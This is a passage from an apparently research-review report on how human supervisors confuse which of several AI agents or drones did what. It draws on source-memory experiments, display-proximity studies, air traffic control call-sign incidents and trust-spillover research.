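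Raw counts of mistakes can mislead when a supervisor has more chances to make one type of mistake than another. Suppose she has three agents that write code and three that search the web, and over a week she credits 30 actions to the wrong agent. For any action, two of the wrong agents are of the same kind as the right one and three are of the other kind, so mistakes made at random would split 12 to 18 on average. If her mistakes split 15 to 15, she has confused agents of the same kind more often than this average, even though the two counts are equal.

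| | Same kind | Other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong agents available for each action | 2 | 3 |
| Mistakes per available agent | 7.5 | 5 |

After the correction, a wrong agent of the same kind is 1.5 times as likely to get the credit as one of the other kind.

After the same correction, the cartoon-animal results differ depending on whether the targets stayed the same across trials. When the same four animals were always the targets and viewers did not know which question was coming, they clicked on a wrong target in 25% of trials and on a nontarget in 9%. With three wrong targets and four nontargets to choose from, that is 8.3% per wrong target and 2.3% per nontarget. When the targets changed on every trial, the rates per animal were nearly equal, at 4.7% and 4%. Viewers whose targets stayed the same confused them mainly with one another, as Pylyshyn's viewers had done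 with circles.

Even corrected counts include lucky guesses, because someone who remembers nothing can still guess an agent of the right kind. Metzger and colleagues therefore used a later version of the method, in which a statistical model separately estimates how often people recognise a statement, remember its exact source, remember only the category, or guess. They told 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements on simplified screenshots of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content. In a surprise test, people saw the 84 statements mixed with 42 new ones and had to say which site each came from, or that it was new.

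Participants remembered the statements well, with an estimated 79% chance of detecting whether a statement was old or new, but they remembered almost nothing about the sources. When they recognised a statement, the chance that they also remembered the site was 1% for AI sites and 5% for human ones. If they had forgotten the site, the chance that they still remembered the category was zero for AI sites and 12% for human ones. Given these estimates, the model predicts that people who recognised a statement would name the right site about 18% of the time if it came from an AI site and 22% if it came from a human one, compared with 17% if they picked one of the six at random.

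This is an extreme case, because the participants had no reason to care which site they were reading, and Metzger and colleagues accept that many may not have looked. A supervisor who expects to give orders to particular agents will pay more attention. Still, the result shows that someone who remembers well what happened may not remember who did it.

### Whose idea was it?

People do better when they have worked with the source themselves, but they still make some striking mistakes. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 people listed five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. They thought of the ideas themselves for half of the problems and took them from a chatbot for the other half. They then developed each idea into a sentence, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot. About a week later, they saw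 the 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. They said which sentences they had worked on, and whether the idea and the wording had each come from themselves or the chatbot.

Participants recognised 86.9% of their own items, but named the right source for 65.8% of the ideas and 72.8% of the sentences. With two possible answers, guessing would give about 50%. Using a statistical model much like Metzger and colleagues', the researchers estimated that people truly remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences.

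| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source | Confidence about the idea's source (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Own | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

When people had written a sentence about a chatbot's idea, they correctly identified the idea's source 37.7% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. This is probably because the test showed them the sentence but not the original idea, so they saw their own wording and concluded that the idea was theirs too. More than half of the participants said they had decided by writing style, which is a sensible clue to who wrote a sentence but a poor one to who had the idea.

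People in this group had an average confidence of 80 out of 100 and were, if anything, slightly more confident when they were wrong.

### What this predicts for supervisors

Nobody in these experiments was supervising agents, so applying the results to drones or software is an inference. The tracking trials lasted seconds, the objects moved fast, and participants had to report identities after the display had hidden or removed them. A supervisor can usually look at a label, so the experiments are most relevant when she acts without checking it or answers from memory.

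A supervisor should confuse similar agents more often than dissimilar ones. Several copies of one coding assistant, writing in the same style in identical windows, give her few clues to tell them apart on the screen or in memory. Colouring agents by group, as *FleetScape* suggests for large fleets, should help, but the remaining mistakes will mostly be between agents in the same group. Suppose there are six agents in two groups of three. A supervisor who remembers nothing about which agent took an action and guesses will be right 1/6 of the time, wrong within the group 1/3 of the time and wrong across groups 1/2 of the time. If she remembers the group, she will be right 1/3 of the time and wrong within the group 2/3 of the time. She makes fewer mistakes overall, but twice as many within the group. This is a good trade-off if the agents in a group do interchangeable work, and less so if each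 has a different job.

Confusion should also rise after agents cross paths. This prediction applies fairly directly to drones on a map, but only by analogy to software agents, for example when two of them edit the same file or their windows swap places.

The prediction about interruptions rests more on the model than on data, because none of these experiments interrupted people and then tested them. If a supervisor has to keep refreshing her knowledge of which agent is where, a phone call that stops her should leave that knowledge out of date. Similarly, the developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed lost track of one session while working in another. Horowitz and colleagues found no reliable decline in accuracy between about 7 and 20 seconds of tracking, but their viewers could keep checking the animals throughout, which an interrupted supervisor can't.

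The prediction that confusion grows with the number of agents has better support, since people identified fewer than three animals whether they followed four or eight. The exact limit probably won't apply to supervisors, because agents on a supervisor's screen often move slowly or not at all, and Ayare and Srivastava cite an experiment in which people followed eight slow-moving objects with 94% accuracy. Familiarity with the agents should also raise the limit. But as in the experiments, a supervisor will probably lose track of which agent is which before she loses track of how many are running and where.

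The chatbot experiment suggests that supervisors may also misattribute work that agents pass to one another. If one agent finds a figure and another writes the report, a supervisor who later rereads the report may credit the figure to the agent that wrote it, as people in the experiment credited themselves with ideas they had only put into words. The supervisor may do even worse than they did, because people can sometimes remember the effort of producing an idea, and she produced neither the figure nor the report.

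## Experiments on placing information next to what it describes

The tracking experiments suggest that people lose the link between an identity and a location when they have to hold it in memory. Text beside an agent should remove that need, because a supervisor can see at a glance what happened and which agent did it. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang moved their event-action pairs next to the drones for this reason, but they never tested the position by itself. Other researchers have tested closeness with cockpit dials, textbook diagrams and chat windows. Placing information near what it describes often helps but sometimes makes no difference, and placing it near the wrong thing does harm.

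### Information that belongs together

The best-known guideline is the proximity compatibility principle, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, largely for aircraft displays. In its main statement, *Proximity compatibility principle*, Wickens and Carswell advise designers to put displays close together in "perceptual space" if people use them for the same task. Two items can be close in this sense if they are near each other, share a colour, are connected by a line or form a single object. For example, an aircraft's attitude indicator uses one moving horizon to show both pitch and bank (the sideways tilt), since pilots often need the two together.

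The principle also implies that placing items close together makes it harder for a person to use one and ignore the rest. *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (Andre and Wickens, 1989) describes an experiment by Eriksen and Eriksen in which people moved a lever left or right depending on the middle letter of a group. People responded more slowly when the surrounding letters called for the opposite movement, and the delay was longer when those letters were closer to the middle one.

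A drone supervisor has to combine some pieces of information and ignore others. To learn that the blue drone is following someone, she has to connect the words "following a person" with that drone, so the two should be close together. She also has to ignore the text about the purple drone, so that text should be far away. Placing text beside each drone meets both needs as long as the drones stay apart. When the blue and purple drones fly close together, the text about each one is also beside the other.

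Educational psychologists reached similar advice by studying split attention. Suppose a textbook shows a triangle ABC with the side BC extended to a point D. Two lines of working appear underneath:

angle ACB = 180° − 55° − 70° = 55°

angle ACD = 180° − 55° = 125°

When the working for a geometry problem is printed apart from the figure, a student has to find the labelled points, work out which angle they mark, and return to the text while remembering why she needed that angle. This effort doesn't teach her any geometry. An integrated version puts each line of working inside the angle it describes, so she doesn't have to match the text to the figure. John Sweller and other psychologists compared materials like these in the classic experiments on split attention, and students generally learned more from the integrated versions. Meta-analyses by Ginns in 2006 and by Schroeder and Cenkci in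 2018 found an average advantage for placing text and picture together.

These meta-analyses measured learning from instructional material, most of which was static. A supervisor's screen keeps changing, and she has to match text to the right agent as she works. A student studying a geometry example also has only one triangle in front of her, while a supervisor's typical mistake would be to match text to the wrong agent out of several. Tests of geometry learning don't measure that mistake.

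### Dials that worked better far apart

Andre and Wickens tested distance and colour in three small experiments with students who had never flown. In the first two, five dials appeared on a screen for 1.5 seconds. Three of them gave an aircraft's airspeed, bank and flap setting, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and the other two were blank clutter. After the dials disappeared, the students usually combined the three readings to estimate how likely the aircraft was to stall, but on about a quarter of the trials they had to recall a single reading instead. If the principle is right, placing the dials close together and giving them the same colour should help with the combined estimate, while spacing them apart and using different colours should help with recalling a single reading.

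The results for colour mostly fit. Nine students were slower at the combined estimate when each of the three dials had its own colour than when all three shared one. Eight other students recalled single readings less accurately when the three dials shared a colour that set them apart from the clutter. In the third experiment, which had ten students and no clutter, different colours made single readings easier to recall, especially when the dials were close together. The gains in the combined estimate from a shared colour were too small to be statistically reliable.

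The results for distance did not fit the prediction. With blank dials cluttering the screen, students generally did best on both tasks when the three useful dials were farthest apart, and worst when the spacing was intermediate. Andre and Wickens explain this by the position of the blank dials. On average, the useful dials were 9.5 cm from the blank ones in the close layout, 7.7 cm in the intermediate layout and 11.3 cm in the wide one, and accuracy rose and fell with these distances. In the third experiment, which had no blank dials, spacing no longer had a reliable effect on either task, but the experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a modest benefit of closeness.

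Support for the principle is clearer when a designer merges several values into one object. *Applying the proximity compatibility and the control-display compatibility principles to engineering design* (2006) compared an interface that kept values separate with one that combined them into a pattern, and found that the principle predicted people's performance well. But merging values is of little use for telling agents apart, since the supervisor needs to keep them separate.

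Recalling a single dial is the closest these experiments come to testing attribution, because the student has to remember which number belonged to which dial. But Andre and Wickens scored answers by how far they were from the right number, so the scores don't show whether a student swapped two dials. In one of their examples, the bank is 3 and the flap setting is 4. A student who answers "4" for the bank may have confused the two dials or slightly misread the bank dial, and the error is one point either way.

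Giving an agent and its text the same colour helps only if nothing irrelevant nearby has that colour. In the first experiment, the computer could show only three colours besides black, so the airspeed dial was white, like the clutter. Students recalled the airspeed less accurately than when all the dials were the same colour, but they recalled the bank, which now had its own colour, more accurately. The cartoon animals with identical twins caused a similar problem.

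### Sources beside an answer

A recent experiment on chat assistants compared text beside an item with several alternatives. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, had 372 people write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. An assistant answered their questions and cited web pages. Everyone could see the same details about each page (its title, website and a short extract), but in one of four layouts:

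| Layout | Details visible without clicking or hovering | Details close to the citation | Average time reading opened pages | Chance of going from writing to looking at sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List that opens on a click | No | No | 69 s | 32% |
| Card that appears on hovering | No | Yes | 23 s | 39% |
| Cards at the end of each answer | Yes | No | 41 s | 42% |
| Sidebar with cards level with the citations | Yes | Yes | 52 s | 52% |

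People with the sidebar were the most likely to turn from their writing to the sources. Some of this may be accidental, since He and Liu counted hovering over a card as looking at it, and a mouse crosses more cards when they are always on the screen. People with the closed list spent the longest reading the pages themselves. Individuals varied enormously, but an extract always in view may make people feel less need to open the page. If brief text beside an agent has the same effect, a supervisor will know what the agent reported but be less likely to check whether it is true.

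A language model then graded the essays for critical thinking. According to He and Liu's statistical model, the difference between the sidebar and the closed list depended on *n*, the number of citations in the assistant's answers:

difference in score = −0.36 + 0.02*n*.

With ten citations, the sidebar group scored 0.16 lower than the group with the closed list. With 26, roughly the average number, it scored 0.16 higher. The two groups are equal at 18 citations, but because the published figures are rounded, the true crossing point could be anywhere from about 14 to 24. He and Liu suggest that the sidebar splits attention when there are few sources and saves people from remembering them when there are many.

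The sidebar may instead have suited people who asked more questions. The researchers did not assign the number of citations, and participants could get more by asking more. The hover cards and the cards at the end also improved relative to the closed list as citations increased, by about 0.01 per citation. Only the sidebar's trend was statistically reliable, but that doesn't show the sidebar was better than the other two.

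It is also unclear whether the sidebar helped because its cards were close to their citations. Many cards would overlap if each were level with its citation, so an algorithm moves them apart and rearranges them as the reader scrolls. When an answer cites a page several times, the page's card stays nearest the first citation. The sidebar did best with many sources, which is when its cards were probably farthest from their citations. Readers may have benefited more from seeing all the sources at once than from having each one near its citation.

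He and Liu found no reliable differences between the layouts in trust or perceived transparency, so those ratings alone would give a designer no reason to prefer one. They did not measure whether people credited claims to the right source. Every essay had to cite at least four sources, so a grader could have checked each claim against the page cited for it.

### Watching one agent in two panels

Computer-use agents click, scroll and type on a screen as a person would. Many show the web page in one panel and messages about what the agent is doing in another. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) asked 14 employees of a technology company to design an agent that ordered from a coffee chain's website and watch it work. Seven had trouble following the page and the messages at the same time. Seven missed quick actions and could not accurately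 recall what the agent had done. One of them expected a single item in the shopping cart and found four.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the divided display caused participants to miss actions, but their lists of participants give little support for this. Of the 14 participants, seven are listed as missing actions and seven as having trouble with the divided display. Only two are on both lists, whereas we would expect an average of 3.5 if the problems were unrelated. Perhaps those who missed the most were also the least aware of struggling. Another explanation for the missed actions is that some participants had designed agents that showed very little of what they were doing. One had turned off the markers that highlighted each action on the page, and did not notice the agent adding four croissants to the cart.

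A similar complaint came up when Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, showed 22 people recordings of OpenAI's Operator shopping and using social media on mock websites. The agent's plan appeared as text in one panel and its actions in the other. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the panels, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. Moving the text closer to the actions would not have helped them, because the text didn't give the reasons.

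Tang and colleagues recommend putting the agent's reasoning on the live page, with highlights and a compact timeline, but they did not build or test this. This design might worsen another problem they found. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had picked, including one who later decided that she would have chosen a different one. An explanation next to the chosen product would give people another reason to look only at that product.

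*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared help on the page with help in a side panel, although its participants were using software themselves instead of supervising an agent. Twelve people worked with two unfamiliar tools for exploring data and building neural networks. They had a chat assistant in a side panel for one tool and, for the other, an assistant that changed the page itself, for example by highlighting a button or adding a note beside it. Tasks took 182 seconds on average with help on the page and 242 seconds with the chat. People completed all 48 tasks correctly with help on the page and 44 of 48 with the chat, a difference that was not statistically significant.

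One task, finding the most fuel-efficient car in a long chart, shows how a divided display can lead to a wrong answer. The chat assistant sensibly told people to sort the cars by miles per gallon, but they struggled to find the small, unlabelled sort button while reading instructions on another part of the screen. Some gave up on sorting, compared only the cars they could see and picked the wrong one. We can't attribute the whole minute saved to the position of the help, because the two assistants also gave different advice in different forms, and the one on the page responded quickly because it usually retrieved prepared suggestions.

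All these studies involved at most one agent at a time, so participants could not credit an action to the wrong agent. That mistake would be possible with several agents that each had two panels, one for messages and one for a page. With four agents, someone who matched the sets of messages to the pages at random would get one right on average.

### What adjacent text costs, and the alternatives

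Text next to an agent has to cover something. On a map, it may hide a road or another drone, and on a web page, it may hide the button the agent is about to press. The texts can also cover one another, and *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of texts that might overlap, which is 6 pairs for four agents and 105 for fifteen. Software can push overlapping texts apart, as He and Liu's sidebar did, but on a crowded map this may leave a text closer to the wrong agent than to its own. Text that moves with a drone is harder to read, but text that stays still is soon beside empty ground or a different drone. Air traffic controllers face all these problems because every aircraft on their screens has a label.

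If text matches the colour of what it describes, a designer can put it wherever there is room. Andre and Wickens summarise an experiment by Harwood and colleagues in which people divided resources between two imaginary teams searching for treasure. Grouping the information by position or by colour sped up decisions by the same amount, and doing both brought no further gain. Colour may therefore be a good substitute for closeness, as long as there are enough colours that people can easily tell apart. However, the experiment measured speed, and a supervisor could match colours quickly but still get some wrong.

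A connecting line also lets the text go in an empty part of the screen, and it doesn't use up colours. But with many agents, the lines will cross, and a supervisor may follow the wrong one at a crossing. None of the experiments described here compared connecting lines with placing the text nearby or matching colours.

Showing text only on demand leaves the screen least cluttered. In He and Liu's experiment, people with hover cards reported more workload as the number of citations grew, but their essays scored better on judging the strength of evidence, perhaps because they looked at one source at a time. With agents, this layout could reduce misattribution, since the supervisor has to point at an agent before she can read about it. But she has to know when to look, and she may not have time in an emergency.

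All these designs depend on the supervisor looking at the agents, but she will often be doing something else. *Sidekick* (2026) places a small movable display beside the user's own work, while the computer-use agent runs in a window behind it. In the test, participants did arithmetic in a browser and could glance at the display to check on the agent. Clicking on the display brought the agent's window and chat to the front. *Sidekick* reports on only one agent, but linking the display to the agent's window could also help with several. A supervisor who read that an agent was stuck could click on the message to go straight to that agent, without remembering or matching its name.

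## Air traffic control, where every aircraft carries a label

For decades, air traffic controllers have used screens that show text beside every aircraft. We can learn from their experience how well a label identifies the thing it is attached to, because controllers have to give each instruction to the right aircraft, and official investigators have looked closely at cases where the wrong one acted on it. The aircraft have human pilots, who follow instructions and can answer questions by radio, so this case can't show whether text helps a supervisor understand an autonomous agent's decisions.

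### What the label contains

A radar system joins successive detections of an aircraft into a moving symbol, called a track, and attaches a label of two to five short rows. According to *Plots, Tracks and Labels*, an article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, the label usually starts with the call sign, the name that pilots and controllers use for the flight on the radio, such as "Qantas 652". The label also gives the altitude, usually with an arrow if the aircraft is climbing or descending, and often the speed and the altitude to which the controller has cleared the aircraft. Controllers enter the cleared altitude themselves, so the label also records what they have told each crew.

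US controllers call the label a data block. FAA's *Section 3. Radar Identification* requires it to show at least the flight's identity and altitude, and requires controllers to keep it on the screen until the aircraft has left their airspace and no potential conflict remains. The software attaches the data block, but FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar* makes the controller responsible for checking that it belongs to the right aircraft.

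The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, requires that controllers can easily see which track each label refers to. Most systems draw a "leader line" between the label and its track, which counts as closeness under the proximity compatibility principle even if the two are some distance apart. Colour usually marks a group of aircraft, such as those on the controller's frequency or about to arrive, so it doesn't identify any single one.

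### When labels overlap

Labels move with their aircraft and often overlap. In *Automatic Prevention of Label Overlap*, Thayer, Johnson and Hopkin (1976) had controllers try several ways to separate them in a simulator, while handling up to about 35 aircraft an hour. Controllers could lengthen a leader line in steps from 16 to 52 mm, swing the label to the other side of the aircraft, place it anywhere on the screen, or hide some of its rows. They could also move the text into a table, leaving a letter and a number beside the aircraft to identify its entry.

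Thayer and colleagues recommended all of these facilities except the table, which would have made controllers match text to objects again. They also found that showing the same flights' details on a second screen did not solve the problem. Researchers in an earlier trial had rejected automatically alternating overlapping labels. They found that software could reposition labels effectively, but recommended that controllers decide when it should.

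Some current systems rearrange labels automatically. Raytheon's patent *System and method for automatic placement of labels for interactive graphics applications* describes software that finds clusters of overlapping labels, calculates free positions for them and slides them there gradually to avoid distracting the controller. Controllers can also filter out the labels of aircraft above or below their own airspace. *Track Label Filtering*, another SKYbrary article, recommends filtering for crowded screens but warns that it carries risks.

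The UK Airprox Board's *Airprox Report No 2025023* describes an incident near Southampton in March 2025. A controller cleared one aircraft to climb to about 18,000 feet, using its full call sign. The crew of a Gulfstream business jet took the instruction as theirs, although their call sign was not similar, and climbed towards the path of an Airbus. Overlapping radio replies contributed to the incident. The controller was working several linked frequencies, and the Gulfstream crew replied on one at the same moment as the cleared aircraft's crew replied on another. The controller heard only the reply from the cleared aircraft.

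The controller could have noticed the mistake from the Gulfstream's label, but another label covered it. The label was also the wrong colour, because controllers normally turn a label green after hearing the crew's first call, and another transmission had blocked that call. Software then warned that the Gulfstream and the Airbus were getting too close, and the controller moved the labels apart and turned the Airbus away. The two aircraft came within 3.5 nautical miles and 700 feet of each other, when the rules required 5 miles or 1,000 feet. The board judged that there was no risk of collision.

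### An order to the wrong aircraft

Call-sign confusion usually involves similar call signs. A controller may address the wrong aircraft, or a crew may act on an instruction meant for another aircraft. ATSB's *Call sign confusion involving Airbus A330, VH-EBA, and Boeing 737, VH-VXF* (2017), a report by Australia's transport safety investigator, describes a controller's mistake near Brisbane in December 2016. Two Qantas flights, QF62 and QF652, were coming in to land, while a third, QF601, was leaving in the opposite direction to QF652.

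| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:16:25 | The controller clears QF62 to descend to 5,000 feet |
| 5:19:15 | The controller clears QF601 to climb to 8,000 feet |
| 5:19:20 | The controller clears QF652 to descend to 9,000 feet, which keeps it above QF601 |
| 5:20:20 | The controller means to clear QF62 to 2,500 feet for its landing approach, but says "652" |
| About 5:20:50 | An alert shows that QF652's crew have selected an altitude below 9,000 feet |

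The crew of QF652 correctly repeated the instruction with their own call sign and set their aircraft to descend to 2,500 feet. Controllers listen to these replies, called read-backs, to catch mistakes. This one came from the wrong aircraft, and the ATSB suggests that the controller missed this because the reply was otherwise as expected.

QF62's label also led the controller to think its crew had understood. The aircraft was level at 5,000 feet, but the label showed 4,900, which the controller took as the start of its descent. When the alert appeared, the controller asked QF652 to confirm that it was staying at 9,000 feet, then told the crew "no, that was for Qantas 62". The crew had already descended below 9,000 feet and had to climb back. QF652 and QF601 came within 2.5 nautical miles and 700 feet of each other, when the rules required 3 nautical miles or 1,000 feet.

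QF652's label was beside the right aircraft and showed the correct callsign and limit of 9,000 feet. But the controller addressed the aircraft by saying a callsign, and "652" differs from "62" by one digit. People also confuse similar items in memory experiments, and here a single slip sent the order to the wrong aircraft. A label can't prevent this unless the controller checks it while speaking or listening.

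A crew can make the opposite mistake and act on a clearance meant for another aircraft. SAIB's *Final Report no. 2211 concerning the serious incident (Airprox)* (2014) describes how a Ryanair crew over Switzerland took a climb clearance meant for another Ryanair flight in 2013. The intended crew didn't answer, and the controller didn't notice that the read-back came from the wrong crew. The aircraft began to climb from about 36,000 feet, and its collision-avoidance system issued a command to descend because of other traffic.

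Labels may still be useful despite these incidents. Investigators don't write reports about the mistakes that a glance at a label prevents, and there is no similar group of controllers working without labels whose mistakes could be compared.

### How often it happens

According to *EVAIR Bulletin No 25* from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, airlines reported more than 800 call sign confusions from 2018 to 2022. Air traffic services sent more than 4,000 reports of similar or confused call signs in the same period. The participating airlines flew just over 34 million flights, so they reported roughly one confusion for every 42,000 flights.

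The true rate is probably higher, because reporting is voluntary and nobody can report a mix-up they never noticed. EUROCONTROL also says that the organisations sending reports have never agreed on what counts as similarity or confusion. Its percentages are also hard to interpret. It puts call-sign confusion at 9.2% of all reports apart from those about GPS failures, but 800 reports is only about 5% of the roughly 16,700 in that group, perhaps because the percentage covers only reports from airlines.

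Reports of confusion rose more in 2022 than in any of the previous ten years. Traffic was recovering from the pandemic, and EUROCONTROL had been urging airlines and controllers to report more. The airline association IATA, which collects its own reports, recorded a slight fall in Europe that year. We can't tell from these reports whether confusion was becoming more common.

Air traffic control played no part in 55% of the confusions recorded in 2022, and EUROCONTROL infers that the problem in those cases was in the cockpit. Crews can't see the labels on a controller's screen, so the labels can't help them decide whether an instruction is for them. At best, the labels help the controller notice afterwards that the wrong aircraft has responded.

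Flight Safety Foundation's *Close Calls* (2006) summarises a Dutch study of 535 incidents in communication between pilots and controllers over about five months. Similar call signs were the most common factor, contributing to 33% of the incidents. The next most common, a change of frequency, contributed to 12%. The study's incidents were all conversations that had already gone wrong, so these percentages don't measure how often similar call signs cause trouble.

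NASA also warns that the voluntary reports in its ASRS database have statistical limits, and says they are valuable mainly as accounts of what happened and why. In one report, the captain of a business jet leaving Teterboro, near New York, followed a clearance meant for an aircraft with a similar-sounding call sign and ended up at the wrong altitude.

### Changing the names

Airlines can make call signs less alike by replacing some digits with letters. *Use of Alphanumeric Callsigns to Reduce Callsign Confusion* (2025), a paper by three aviation associations (ACI, CANSO and IATA) and the United Arab Emirates, gives the example of Qatar Airways, which changed QTR672 to QTR71C and QTR663 to QTR43F. Both old call signs began with 6 after the airline's prefix, but the new ones have no character in common there. Letters also give an airline more call signs to choose from, since two digits followed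 by a letter allow 2,600 combinations, compared with 1,000 for three digits.

Using letters in call signs can also cause problems. EUROCONTROL mentions a call sign ending in 5 that looked like it ended in S on the pilot's screen. Some airports' systems still can't process alphanumeric call signs, so airlines can't always use them.

The evidence that call signs that include letters reduce confusion is thin. In Britain in 1997, pilots and controllers reported 72 incidents in which call signs were similar or mixed up and aircraft then came too close or departed from procedures. The CAA, the British aviation regulator, found that 92% of these incidents involved only numeric call signs, but that could partly reflect how many flights had numeric call signs at the time.

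The United Arab Emirates' *Use of Alphanumeric Callsigns to Reduce Callsign Confusion* (2025) says that alphanumeric call signs have reduced conflicts within airlines but not between them, because airlines choose their call signs separately. It gives no figures from before the change. It reports that 30% of confusions in the Middle East involve different airlines, but this share would rise even if the change worked as intended. Suppose there were 80 confusions within airlines and 20 between them. If the new call signs halved the first number and left the second unchanged, the share between airlines would rise from 20% to 33%, even though there would be 40 fewer confusions overall.

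Software can look for similar call signs before flights take off. EUROCONTROL's Call Sign Similarity De-Confliction Tool checks an airline's schedule against a set of rules. *An expert system to manage call sign similarity* (Lombardi, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2024) applied some of those rules to planning data to show that an automated check was feasible. A EUROCONTROL bulletin covering 2013 to 2017 reported that airlines using the tool had on average two to seven times fewer problems than others. In 2022, however, airlines using the tool had more confusions within their own fleets than non-users did.

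The tool could still be working despite the reversal. EUROCONTROL points out that more airlines now use it, and the 2022 comparison appears to use raw counts. If users flew 80% of flights and the tool halved their rate of confusion, they would still have twice as many confusions as everyone else (80 × ½ = 40, against 20). The earlier result is not much better evidence, since airlines that chose the tool may have differed from the others in size or in how they reported confusions. A fair test would compare each airline's confusions per flight before and after it adopted the tool.

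A schedule check also misses conflicts that arise on the day. *2 planes with the same flight number avoid possible disaster* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) describes two jets near Phoenix in August 2026 that were both called American 2482. One aircraft normally flies from Chicago to Phoenix and back under that number. Weather delayed it in Chicago, so the airline sent a different aircraft out of Phoenix on time, and one was departing as the other arrived. The controller called them "American 2482 on the arrival" and "American 2482 on the departure", and kept them safely apart.

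### Warnings and read-back

The Phoenix controller made up a better name on the spot, and Australian controllers have official advice for dealing with similar call signs. They can stress the digits that differ, say the call sign twice, warn crews that a similar one is on the frequency, or give an aircraft a different call sign for the rest of its flight. The Brisbane controller did none of these. The habit of adding "heavy" to a large aircraft's call sign wouldn't have distinguished the two arriving flights, because both were heavy.

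Airlines can get warnings too. Before the 2016 incident, ATSB's *Call sign confusion between two aircraft operated by the same operator* had included a confidential report that another Brisbane controller told the wrong one of an airline's flights to descend. Australia's air traffic service was sending domestic airlines a monthly list of conflicting call signs, but it paused the list during 2016 to upgrade its software and later resumed it on the old system. The ATSB doesn't say that the pause contributed to the incident.

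Researchers have begun to automate read-back checks. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a language model to compare what a controller said with what the pilot repeated. In one example, the controller told CCA118 to turn to heading 330, and the pilot read back "30" and gave the call sign as CCA1118. A faster check passed the reply as correct, but the language model flagged both errors. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) extracts call signs and numbers from the audio and compares them. It illustrates the method with individual cases, including one in which the system found a read-back error.

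Neither comparison would have helped in Brisbane, where the instruction and the read-back matched. The alert there caught the mistake by comparing the altitude the controller had entered for QF652 with the altitude its crew had selected. These differed because the controller had entered one altitude and told the crew another. Near Southampton, a read-back checker using the combined audio would have received only the correct reply, although one that monitored each frequency separately might have detected the Gulfstream's.

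Many systems also let controllers send a crew a text message through the aircraft's label, so they select the recipient on the screen instead of saying its call sign. They could still open the wrong label, especially where two overlap.

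## Trust and blame that pass from one agent to another

Trust spillover and misplaced blame can both happen even when a supervisor knows exactly which agent did what. Clearer labels do little to prevent either error in such cases, because the supervisor has already identified the agents correctly.

### Gauges with automated aids

Much of the research on trust spillover uses a simple monitoring task. A participant watches several gauges, each with an automated aid that reports whether there is a fault. She can agree with the aid or overrule it, and how often she agrees shows how much she relies on it. Her trust is component-specific if she judges each aid by its own record, and system-wide if she forms one opinion of the whole set and applies it to every aid.

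In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people watch two gauges with the help of automated aids while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. The two aids differed in reliability, but people seemed to form a single estimate of reliability from their experience of both. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, describe the later journal version of the study, in which an aid could be 100%, 85% or 75% reliable and one unreliable aid lowered people's trust in an accurate one.

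For example, suppose one aid is always right and the other is right 75% of the time, for an average of 87.5%. Someone who applies that average to both aids, and overrules the perfect one accordingly, will be wrong on one in eight of its readings, when she could have avoided all mistakes on that gauge by always agreeing with the aid.

In a two-gauge experiment, one unreliable aid makes up half the system, so later experiments used more gauges. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four gauges with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance, but how often they agreed with the aids still showed largely system-wide trust. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight gauges, with one aid that was 70% reliable in some conditions,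 and again found that trust spilled over from one aid to another.

Simple averaging can't easily explain that last result. One 70% aid among four lowers the average to 92.5%, and one among eight lowers it only to 96.25%. Either people respond to a difference of less than four points, or they give errors more weight than an average would. False alarms also spread distrust more than missed faults did. People may notice false alarms more, since a missed fault produces no signal.

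Rice and colleagues also ran two surveys. In one, 94 people imagined a flight, in some cases one on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and then rated their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat's video screen. In the other, 120 people imagined a rental car, in some cases one with a faulty low-fuel light. Rice and colleagues report that in both surveys distrust spread to devices that had not failed. However, their main test averages all five devices, including the faulty one, so a large drop in trust in that device alone could produce the same result.

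In the surveys, how negatively people said they feel when automation fails predicted how much trust they lost in the other devices, accounting for about a fifth of the variation. It was the only predictor among a dozen or so characteristics, which included age, gender and familiarity with automation.

### One unreliable drone among four

*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) used drones instead of the gauges. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. 161 students supervised four simulated drones that flew to targets and classified them as friendly or enemy. A student could accept the classification or first look at a photograph of the target for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students all four drones were always right, and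 for others the first drone was right 70% of the time.

This is a proper test of spillover because the other three drones performed identically for everyone. The study also tested a remedy by telling "informed" students each drone's accuracy at the start and giving them feedback after every response. The other students got neither.

Uninformed students with a bad drone trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. This could reflect system-wide trust, or the students may not have known which drone was making the mistakes. They could catch an error only by looking at the photograph, and they then had to remember which drone had made it. A student who noticed several errors but forgot which drone had made them would also have distrusted all four about equally. Asking each student which drone was least accurate would have helped to separate spillover from misattribution,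 but neither account mentions such a question.

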